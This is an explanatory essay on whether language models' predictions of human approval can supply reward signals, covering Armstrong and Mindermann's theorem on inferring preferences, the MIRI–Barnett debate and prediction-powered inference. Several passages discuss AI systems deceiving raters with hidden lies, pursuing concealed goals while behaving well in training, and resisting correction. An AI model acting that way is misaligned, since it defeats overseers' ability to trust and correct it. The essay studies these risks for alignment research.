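A language model's estimate for the average user can become a reasonable guess about one person after two observations. Suppose the model gives a 70 per cent probability that a new user prefers short answers, and the user then asks for more detail. If people who prefer short answers do this after 20 per cent of replies, and people who prefer long ones after 60 per cent, the two possibilities now have weights of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that the user prefers short answers falls to 0.14/0.32, or 44 per cent. A second request lowers it to 21 per cent.

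This works less well when the prior is overconfident. An AI that started at 99 per cent would need five such requests to conclude that the user probably prefers long answers, and one that started at 100 per cent would never reach that conclusion. Smith's finding that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal is therefore a particular problem for this plan. The calculation also relies on the figures of 20 and 60 per cent, which link what users want to what they do. An impossibility theorem on inferring preferences implies that behaviour alone cannot establish that link.

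Dearnaley uses the term "basin of attraction" for the range of starting points from which an AI would eventually become fully aligned with human values. To be in the basin, an AI must be willing to change its own ranking of outcomes. It can't use its current ranking to decide whether to do this, because any replacement will look worse by that ranking. The AI must also care what people want while it makes the changes. Finally, the AI and the humans working with it must be good enough at research that the changes are improvements on the whole.

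The process is supposed to align an AI, but it works only if the AI already cares what people want, which is part of being aligned. Dearnaley accepts that an AI with no such interest would not converge on alignment. But Dearnaley's earlier essay, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, argues that even a crude approximation to alignment might be enough, because a capable AI could work out the rest. On this view, an AI gets its purpose from its makers, as all built things do, whereas living things get theirs from evolution. An AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended therefore has a design flaw and ought to correct it.

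This argument seems too quick, because an AI could agree that its makers would call it defective and still have no wish to be repaired, much as people who use contraceptives are unmoved by what natural selection "intended". Dearnaley answers that people evolved and so, unlike a tool, have no maker's intention to live up to. But that concerns the meaning of the word "purpose", and a definition doesn't give an AI a motive. Dearnaley also points out that an AI built from a language model would have learned from human text to think like a human, self-interest included, so developers would have to train it to see that self-interest is inappropriate in something that people built.

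### Simulated approval as the target

*Fragility of value vs LLMs*, a question that a user of the forum LessWrong posted in April 2022, describes the most direct way to turn prediction into reward. The user suggested training a language model further on moral opinions, describing a possible world to it, and asking, "would a human say that was a more beautiful world than today"? A more powerful AI would then take the predicted approval as its utility function. In that arrangement, the user wrote, "understanding and valuing are synonymous". The language model would only have to predict approval accurately, without caring about anyone, and training would push the other AI towards whatever the model predicted people would approve of.

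One reply objected that language models learn to predict text, not to simulate people. Such a model might repeat the dominant theory of human values even if it had also learned that people value something else. The forecasting results weaken this objection a little, because GPT-4 had to predict responses to particular materials and could not do so from a general theory alone.

They do not answer the same reply's other objection, which is that even a perfect simulation of human approval would reward deception. Another participant explained how the problem grows with ability. An AI that lies badly can avoid being caught in a lie only by telling the truth, so rewarding it for either honesty or not getting caught will produce honesty. Once it can hide its lies, rewarding it for not getting caught no longer ensures honesty. If people approve of a well-hidden lie more than an unwelcome truth, an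 accurate prediction of their approval gives the lie the higher score.

Others worried that a strong enough optimiser would find descriptions of worlds that the language model wrongly rates as wonderful. The questioner accepted this, but thought the scheme might still work for weaker AIs, which could then help with alignment research. That is a reasonable hope, but only tests in actual training can settle how weak the AI would have to be.

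### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger do not deny that language models know a lot about human values, but they think Barnett infers too much from progress on the easier part of the problem. Commenting on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He compared better prediction to smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but rough bearings are not what stops people from building one.

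In 2024 Yudkowsky restated the point in terms of information. He supposed that it takes 13,333 yes-or-no answers to specify what you want from a device as powerful as the one in the burning-building story, though he thinks any number between a hundred and a billion would pose much the same problem. A superintelligence will learn those answers as beliefs, because it needs them to predict people, but somebody still has to get them into its preferences. On this account, the 2007 essay was about how much information has to go into the preferences, and did not imply that an AI would fail to learn that information.

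Barnett replies that a developer with such a function to call no longer has to put all of that into the AI piece by piece. The goal can be a short instruction to maximise the language model's score. A critic in the comments on Barnett's post objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be built into the system and given everything relevant to each decision. This is a fair answer for reward signals, since speed and cost are much of the reason for simulating raters. It doesn't settle whether the AI in training would adopt a high score as its goal.

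MIRI's side argues that caring should be harder to instil than knowledge because, as one participant put it, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI with mistaken ideas about chemistry will make bad predictions, and training that improves its reasoning there will tend to help it in economics too. An AI with the wrong goal may still predict everything perfectly well. An opponent objected that developers can also select against wrong preferences, by rewarding good conduct across a large share of the training examples. MIRI's side replied with the example of a developer who wants an AI to value diamonds. An AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get there, will behave just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training will reward them equally. This would be true even if a flawless model of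 human values supplied the reward, because the reward depends on what the AI does, which is the same in both cases.

Barnett answers that current models carry out instructions as well as understand them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further and argue that developers largely get what they train for. They write that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, which is more like how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. They also compare suspecting that friendly models conceal alien goals to suspecting that a colleague who brings in cookies plans to poison the office. In their view, either suspicion could be true, but without specific evidence neither is a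 good explanation of the friendly behavior.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* adds that evaluating an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to judge an AI slightly smarter than themselves, reward it accordingly, and then use it to help align an even smarter one.

Ordinary behaviour is some evidence about motives, and Barnett and his co-authors are right that the story about pi needs more support than the fact that it is possible. But if developers do get what they train for, an AI trained on simulated approval would pursue simulated approval, even where the simulation misjudges people. The accuracy of the predictions therefore matters more if Barnett's optimism about what AIs will care about is justified.

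Both sides accept that language models understand much of what people value, and that understanding alone doesn't make an AI care. They disagree about whether specifying a value function was ever the hard part. The passages Barnett collected give him a good case that MIRI saw it as a serious difficulty. In the 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good value-learning process and in connecting the AI correctly to the resulting objective, so he included both specifying values and getting the AI to pursue them. More recently he has written that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early, but says MIRI never suggested that this ability would solve a major part of alignment.

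Yudkowsky and Soares now grant something close to Barnett's narrower claim. In their supplement, they accept that developers who point an AI indirectly at what people want would not have to list every human preference and weight each one correctly. They say the indirect approach avoids only this difficulty, which they consider much less important than whether an AI would let people correct it after a mistake.

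## The case that behaviour cannot settle what people want

Barnett's argument relies on a function that developers can query about how good an outcome is, and somebody has to check its answers against what people want. The obvious evidence, what people do, is not enough for this check. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a perfect forecast of everything a person would do is compatible with every possible account of what that person wants.

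Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the practical difficulty with a smart pantry that learns its owner's preferences from eating patterns and restocks the kitchen. Suppose the owner finishes a packet of biscuits every night and regrets it every morning. The pantry could correctly predict that the owner will eat biscuits again tomorrow, order more, and make the owner's life worse.

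### One smoker, two explanations

Maria buys a pack of cigarettes most days and tells her sister most evenings that she wants to quit. To explain this, we have to guess both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what she wants as a reward function. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes her foresight, haste and weakness of will. The result is her policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation.

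Here are two explanations of Maria, with invented dollar values for what a pack does for her:

| | Contented smoker | Struggling smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure from a pack | $20 | $20 |
| Later harm from a pack | $10 | $20 |
| Weight her planner gives to later harm | Full | Half |
| She buys if the price is below | $10 | $10 |
| Why she says she wants to quit | It ends the argument with her sister | She means it |
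| What a pack costing $8 is really worth to her | +$2 | −$8 |

Both explanations predict the same purchases at every price, because Maria's decision depends only on the harm multiplied by the weight she gives it, which is $10 either way. Another year of watching her shop would therefore not help an assistant decide between them. But the right help depends on which one is true. If Maria is contented, the assistant should find her the cheapest cigarettes and stop nagging. If she is struggling, it should take cigarettes off the shopping list and book her an appointment at a clinic.

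Even behaviour that might seem more revealing can be explained in more than one way. If Maria paid for a box that locks her cigarettes away until evening, we would suspect that she doesn't trust herself. Someone who believed she was a contented smoker could answer that she enjoys looking as if she is trying to quit. That explanation is contrived, but nothing she does refutes it.

Economists have met the same problem in real data. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that Americans smoked less once their state had enacted a cigarette tax increase, even before it took effect, so smokers do look ahead. This fits the "rational addiction" model, then standard in economics, in which smokers foresee their addiction and judge it worthwhile. It also fits a model in which smokers look ahead but put too much weight on the present. Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish the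 two with their data, but they estimated that the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher under the second model. In that model, a pack does about $30 of damage to the smoker, roughly 100 times the estimated damage to everyone else.

Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, therefore looked beyond purchases to surveys of happiness in the United States and Canada. In both countries, higher cigarette taxes made the people most likely to smoke report being happier, which the economists took as support for the inconsistent model. This approach seems sensible, but it assumes that people who say they are happier are better off. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and someone determined to defend the view that smokers are content could explain away the answers too.

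### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann show that rival explanations exist for any behaviour whatever. Their definitions are:

- A policy π gives an action for every situation.
- A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 for every combination of a situation and an action.
- A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy.

A planner and a reward function together explain a person if p(R) = π, which means that they predict exactly what the person does.

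The proof assumes an observer who knows π perfectly, which means knowing what Maria would do in every situation, including those that will never arise. Such an observer could learn nothing more by watching her. Better prediction only brings a model closer to the knowledge that the theorem already assumes, so the theorem would still apply however high a model scored in the *Nature* study.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

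As Armstrong and Mindermann say, this proof is trivial. It works because they put no limit on how irrational a person can be. Maria might want to smoke, or she might want to quit, or to swim the Channel, and be very bad at acting on that desire. Her behaviour rules out planners that could never produce it, but every reward function remains possible.

Some ambiguity in a reward is harmless, such as the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores. But the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can reverse the ranking of outcomes, and watching the person in more environments may not resolve it. They compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* cannot establish what *ought* to be without some further assumption.

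They then ask how badly an assistant could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. Let V(a, R) be the total reward, according to R, that the assistant can expect if it follows policy a, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could get. The assistant's regret is the difference:

Reg(a, R) = V*(R) − V(a, R)

Everitt and colleagues had shown, for a system that receives corrupted rewards, that every policy a satisfies

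max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × (max over all policies a′ and all R of Reg(a′, R))

Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. Maria's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, so the bound applies to an assistant whose only evidence is her behaviour.

Suppose the assistant must decide once whether to supply Maria with cigarettes. Either supplying them is worth 1 and withholding them −1, or the other way round. If it wrongly supplies them, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in both cases, which is the lowest regret any policy can guarantee.

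This is a bound on the worst case and doesn't imply that an assistant will usually do so badly. An assistant that thought Maria was 90 per cent likely to be struggling would withhold the cigarettes and might well be right. But it would have to get that probability from something other than her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, seems a natural way to rule out a planner that ignores what a person wants. The choice between theories matters more here than in physics, though. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity made the same predictions in every case, we could use either one. But an assistant would act differently depending on which of two explanations of Maria it accepted, even if both always made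 the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They construct three "degenerate" explanations that are about as simple as an explanation can be, though nobody would take them seriously.

| Planner | Reward function | Maria, on this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | wants nothing and buys cigarettes anyway |
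| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | always does the thing she least wants to do |

All three explanations predict Maria's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that believed the indifferent explanation would have no reason to do anything for her. If it believed the greedy explanation, it would help her carry on exactly as she is, and if it believed the anti-greedy one, it would try to stop everything she does.

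Occam's razor doesn't remove the degenerate explanations because they are almost as short as any perfectly predictive explanation can be. Any explanation that predicts Maria perfectly can be run to produce her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each degenerate explanation is that shortest program plus a few lines. If the shortest program takes a million bits, a degenerate explanation might take a few hundred more.

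A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects Maria in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full explanation would have to quantify the effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

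People have goals and reason about them, so the shortest program for Maria's behaviour might work through her actual goals. Even then, the sensible explanation would only be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and about as simple as its own opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation (p, R), and replace the planner with one that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. The new program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't tell us whether Maria likes or hates the things we think she likes.

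Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length still does not rule out the indifferent explanation. A programming language could be designed to make the sensible explanation very short, but its designer would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

The theorem leaves room for evidence about how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see which estimate she used and what she did with it. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning, which is itself a hard problem.

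### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, made a related argument in an earlier essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical limit on data, and he thought it was still wide open.

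Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and the forecasting results look like that progress. He asked what would remain to be solved afterwards, and answered that an assistant needs a model of people's mistakes. An assistant that copied a perfectly accurate model of Maria would buy cigarettes whenever she would. To improve on her choices, it has to know which ones are mistakes, which is why he wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

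The usual way of training a model can't supply this, because it rewards accuracy, and the contented and struggling explanations are equally accurate. There may also be no natural answer to find. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them. He accepts that a crude error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

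Manipulation widens the gap between predicting what people do and knowing what they want. A perfect forecaster can predict what people will buy after seeing a manipulative advertisement, since people's policy includes how they respond to manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system could show people such advertisements, watch them buy the product, and naively conclude that they really like it. The forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the system had overridden what people wanted.

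Existing reward models contain a very simple model of human error. The Bradley–Terry formula in effect treats every choice of the lower-scoring answer as a random mistake. If raters consistently pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the formula treats this as a preference for length.

The choice of error model can matter more than the amount of data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically irrational person as someone who only makes random slips can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. But with the right error model, an irrational person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better of two answers, however small the difference, so the choices show only which answer is better. If a rater picks the worse answer 27 per cent of the time, and errs in the way the formula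 assumes, we can also infer that the gap in scores is 1.

### Can human text supply the missing assumptions?

The theorem implies that assumptions about what people want, or how they go wrong, must come from somewhere other than observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't despair at the result, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

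The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned how much the theorem matters in practice. His example is a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, where it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, Armstrong agrees, but recalls playing chess against his young daughter, trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. People use context to tell the two cases apart. Armstrong argues that language models have learned to do this from human text, which is full of judgements about what people were trying to do.

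Armstrong tested GPT-3 with prompts in which Kasparov made a weak chess move. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was his young daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The test was fairly easy, since the prompt about his daughter mentioned that he was trying to encourage her. Still, Armstrong concluded that language models overcome the problem his theorem had raised, as long as their words mean what ours do and they extend ideas such as "flourishing" to new situations as we would.

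Text can add to the evidence from Maria's behaviour. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports that 71.5 per cent of smokers in a 2014 national survey of American adults regretted having started. A language model that has learned this, along with many accounts of people failing to quit, has good grounds for thinking that Maria is struggling, and most of us would reach the same conclusion in the same way.

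Inferring what people want from their regret depends on assuming that expressions of regret are mostly sincere. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong considers someone who says they are happy after receiving a sword and unhappy after receiving an iPhone. If we assume the regret is sincere, this person prefers the sword. But they might also want to lie about that preference and be very bad at lying. Armstrong thinks assumptions of this kind are part of the definition of what a person wants, so observation can't show them to be correct. One reader objected that this takes a stance against moral realism, the view that there are independent facts about value. Even if such facts exist, a person's behaviour alone won't reveal them.

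For ordinary cases, the reply from human text seems to me largely successful.

The theorem implies that inferring what people want requires assumptions from outside behaviour, and a model that has learned how people tell mistakes from preferences can supply them. A developer could test the model by asking it to predict which acts people would call mistakes and comparing its predictions with what people say, much as researchers have done with everyday norms. Accurate predictions would show that the model has learned the assumptions people share, but the developer would still have to trust that those assumptions are right.

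*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) offers some evidence that language models can identify people's likely reasons for their choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard preference model favours one explanation over the other. The researchers had a language model list plausible reasons for choices, then used those reasons to guide what a preference model learned. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, this improved predictions of further choices, and letting participants correct the inferred reasons could improve them again. Predicting choices is a good test of whether a model has found the features people respond to, but it can't test whether a choice was a mistake, because someone content with a choice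 and someone struggling against it can choose the same things. Participants also preferred the profiles that the method inferred, and this result is more relevant because they were judging an explanation of themselves.

Shared judgement helps less when people disagree. Human text includes both the rational addiction model and criticism of it, and a language model has presumably learned both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

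The same change in behaviour can count as a bias in one case and a preference in another. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions and narratives*, Armstrong points out that almost everyone calls it a bias when a random number changes what people will pay. If a compliment or an insult from the seller has the same effect, the case is less clear. If the seller's insult and the buyer's response will be broadcast to the world, he considers the change perfectly rational. To classify these cases, a model needs information about what matters to people, which is what the developer hoped to learn from it.

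A developer might try to filter out insincere statements by training on examples that people have labelled as lies, but would then have to trust the labellers. Armstrong expects a definition of human values built from such statements and labels to be somewhat useful, but to have "some hideous edge case failures".

The developer's choices also affect which assumptions a model applies. A reader who repeated Armstrong's chess prompts got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but the original version gave a huge range of unhelpful ones. The sensible answers may therefore be partly due to OpenAI's raters as well as to human text in general. If a developer uses such a model to infer raters' values from their choices, earlier raters have already influenced the answer.

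*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving more of the judgement to the person concerned, with algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want on reflection. An assistant could show Maria what she spends on cigarettes and what she has said about quitting, then ask which it should act on. She might give one answer in the evening, when she is talking to her sister, and another the next morning, when she wants a cigarette. The assistant would still need a rule for which answer to follow, and it can't get that rule from her behaviour.

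## The case for simulated answers as a supplement to real ones

Many social scientists think a language model's predictions can supplement people's answers but can't replace them. They have the model predict everyone's answer, put the same question to a small random sample of real people, and use the model's errors on that sample to correct the rest of its predictions. They don't have to decide beforehand whether the model predicts people's answers accurately, because they can measure its errors on the sample.

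### How far to trust a simulated participant

Van Loon (2026) argues in *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data* that simulated participants alone offer little evidence for or against a theory, because they differ from real people in ways that are hard to predict. But van Loon also thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore predictions that are often surprisingly accurate. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) therefore treat predictions as "auxiliary measurements" in an experiment, where they have a prediction for every participant but a real answer from only some.

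Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University has made the most detailed argument against replacing people outright. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then use its uncorrected answers to related questions that no person has answered. Even small errors can spoil the result if they differ between the groups the researchers want to compare.

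Suppose average support for closing the town centre to cars is 40 among car owners and 60 among other residents. A model that predicts 37 and 63 is three points off for each group, and if the groups are the same size, its errors cancel in the overall average. But the model overstates the gap between the groups, predicting 26 points instead of 20. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were right 90 per cent of the time. An analysis that treated those labels as real was off by roughly 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

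Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They discuss five problems with simulated participants, including a lack of variety and poor performance in unfamiliar settings, and consider all five tractable. To illustrate the lack of variety, they cite a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20, receive that many points, and get 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

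Anthis and colleagues would use simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes do fairly little harm. Later they expect complete simulated studies, including tests of policies too large to try on people. According to Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, Anthis thought one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. Hullman was more doubtful in a 2025 blog post, arguing that models may never be good substitutes for participants because checking a simulation requires collecting the human answers it was supposed to make unnecessary.

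Vivalt's results suggest that Anthis was right to expect progress, at least in forecasts of average effects. But supplying a reward signal is very different from the uses that Anthis and colleagues recommend today, such as piloting a study. If a simulated pilot is misleading, the researcher finds out when the real study runs. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores immediately, usually without anyone checking them.

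### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, the main method for combining simulated and real answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that it closely resembles methods survey statisticians already used.

Suppose a council wants to know the average support for closing the town centre among 50,000 residents.

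1. A language model predicts every resident's answer from what the council knows about that person. The predictions average 62.
2. The council picks 100 residents at random and asks them. Their real answers average 50.
3. The model's predictions for those same 100 people average 60, so it overstated their support by 10 points.
4. The council subtracts 10 from 62 and gets a corrected estimate of 52.

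The general formula, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, includes a weight, λ, that sets how much the predictions count:

estimate = average real answer + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the people asked)

With λ at 1, this is 50 + (62 − 60), or 52 again. The 100 residents happened to have predicted support two points below the town's, so the council raises their average by two points. With λ at 0, the council ignores the model and reports 50.

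Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but not biased. Over many random samples, its errors still average out to zero. The people asked are a random sample of everyone, so on average the model's predictions for them have the same mean as its predictions for everyone, and the bracket in the formula averages zero. If the model added 30 points to every prediction, both averages in the bracket would rise by 30 and the estimate would not change. If the predictions were pure noise, the bracket would contain noise centred on zero.

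Supplementing real answers with simulated ones depends on two conditions that Song and colleagues consider largely untestable. The people asked must be a random sample, not volunteers. The model also must not have trained on their answers, or its errors on them would be misleadingly small.

### What the predictions are worth in people

The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary from one random sample to another, is

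variance = σ²/n + λ²s² × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λc/n

n is the number of people asked, and N is the number of predictions. σ² is the variance of real answers, s² is the variance of predictions, and c is their covariance, which is positive if the model tends to predict higher answers for people who give higher ones. The first term is the variance from using real answers alone. The second is the noise the predictions add, and the third is the noise they remove.

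With unlimited predictions, 1/N disappears. The best weight is then c/s², and the variance becomes

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between predictions and people's answers to the question. Chen and colleagues explain that this is more than a limit of one formula. If the best guess about a person's answer rises in a straight line with the prediction, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples.

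Suppose real answers and predictions both have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average answer from 100 people then has a variance of 400/100, or 4. Predictions that correlate with real answers at 0.2 reduce that variance to 3.84, which the council could also achieve by asking about 104 people without a model. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 1.44, equivalent to asking about 278 people.

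| Correlation with people's answers | Reduction in variance | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The choice of weight matters when predictions are weak. In this example, the best weight at a correlation of 0.2 is also 0.2. If the council kept λ at 1, the variance would be 6.4, and its survey of 100 people would be only as precise as using the real answers of about 63 people alone. A good weight also corrects for exaggeration. If a model doubles the differences between people, the best λ halves and the estimate is just as precise as before.

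The model's usefulness here depends on the correlation between predicted and real answers within a single question, which is only about 0.2 in studies of digital twins. The much higher correlations in the *Nature* study don't help because they are between the forecast and real effects of different treatments. A model that predicts 50 for every resident might have the town's average exactly right, but both averages in the bracket would be 50, so the model would contribute nothing. The method has this limitation because it doesn't require anyone to trust the model. A council that did trust the forecast could start from 50 and revise it as answers came in, much as Dearnaley's value learner would, but then any error in the forecast would affect the result.

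The council also has to estimate the best weight from the same few human answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when the predictions still help. For normally distributed answers, their correlation with people's answers must be above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people. With 20 people the threshold is 0.24, so a model with a correlation of 0.2 would make the estimate worse. The same model would start to help at 28 people. Developers would most want these savings when they have few human answers, but that is also when the savings are least reliable.

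Measured gains in effective sample size have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human responses and increased the effective sample size by up to 14 per cent. Gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human responses.

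Better models should increase the gains, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. If half of the variation in answers came from passing moods, even a perfect forecast of each person's lasting view would make answers from 100 people at most as informative as answers from 200. Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, expects larger gains for text labelling, because people's labels are usually less noisy than their survey answers. Some of the judgements that go into a reward are similar to text labelling, such as whether a reply contains a factual error. Whether a user would enjoy a more casual tone is probably closer to a survey question.

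Even with very good predictions, most of the money should go to people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works through an invented experiment with a budget of $5,000, in which a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The package recommends spending 97 per cent of the budget on 970 people and the rest on predictions for 7,500 further cases. The result is about as precise as asking 1,900 people without a model. But the invented predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 and 0.77 in the two versions of the experiment, well above what the real applications imply.

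### Mixing real and simulated preferences in a reward model

The same method can reduce the cost of evaluating an AI system. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to cases where a language model rates many outputs and people rate a few. Suppose people prefer the new version of an assistant to the old one on half of all prompts, and a simulated rater agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, whichever version they chose. The correlation between simulated and human judgements is then 0.6, and 100 human judgements combined with many simulated ones give about as precise an estimate as 156 human judgements alone. If the simulated rater agrees only 60 per cent of the time, the correlation is 0.2 and the equivalent number is 104.

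The developer wants an average over many prompts, so it helps to know on which of them most people would prefer the new version. The council wanted the average answer to one question, so only differences between residents counted. Language models' forecasting skill is therefore more valuable for the developer than in a survey on a single proposal.

Developers could also correct the loss that trains a model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the formula for training losses in general, and *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) adapts it to machine learning for wireless networks. Using it on a reward model's preference data is an extrapolation from that work. A simulated rater would choose between the two answers in, say, 100,000 comparisons, and people would judge a random 2,000 of them. The developer would then train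 the reward model to minimise

loss on real choices + λ × (loss on simulated choices for all comparisons − loss on simulated choices for the comparisons that people judged)

The bracket again averages zero, so on average the reward model learns from the human choices. In the earlier example, simulated raters exaggerated the majority for answer A, which raised the gap in scores from 0.85 to 2.94. With this correction, the exaggeration appears in both terms of the bracket and cancels on average, so the best-fitting gap returns to 0.85.

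If the developer also sends people the comparisons on which the simulated rater has low confidence, the sample is no longer random. Suppose the simulated rater has low confidence on 1,000 comparisons and gets 30 per cent of them wrong, and has high confidence on 9,000 and gets 10 per cent wrong. Its overall error rate is 12 per cent. If people judge 500 of the low-confidence comparisons and 450 of the high-confidence ones, they will find about 195 errors in 950 comparisons, or 21 per cent, and the developer will overcorrect.

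Hullman and colleagues describe a solution from research on labelling data. The developer decides in advance how likely each comparison is to go to a person, then divides each result by that probability. Each doubtful comparison had a one-in-two chance, so it counts twice, and each confident one had a one-in-20 chance, so it counts 20 times. The estimated number of errors is 150 × 2 + 45 × 20, or 1,200 in 10,000, which is the correct 12 per cent. The method fails if people never see the confident cases, where three-quarters of the errors are. The developer would also have to keep collecting human judgements during training, because a correction measured on the assistant's old outputs may not hold for its new ones.

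### A corrected average can still be wrong about Ana

The main objection to using this method for a personal reward is that it corrects the model's average but not its errors about individuals. Ana, Ben and Chloe rated closing the town centre at 40, 60 and 50. If a model predicts 70, 50 and 60, its average is ten points too high, and subtracting ten from each prediction gives 60, 40 and 50. The average is now right, but the predictions have Ana in favour of the closure and Ben against it, when the opposite is true. An assistant relying on them would campaign for the closure on Ana's behalf, even though she opposes it.

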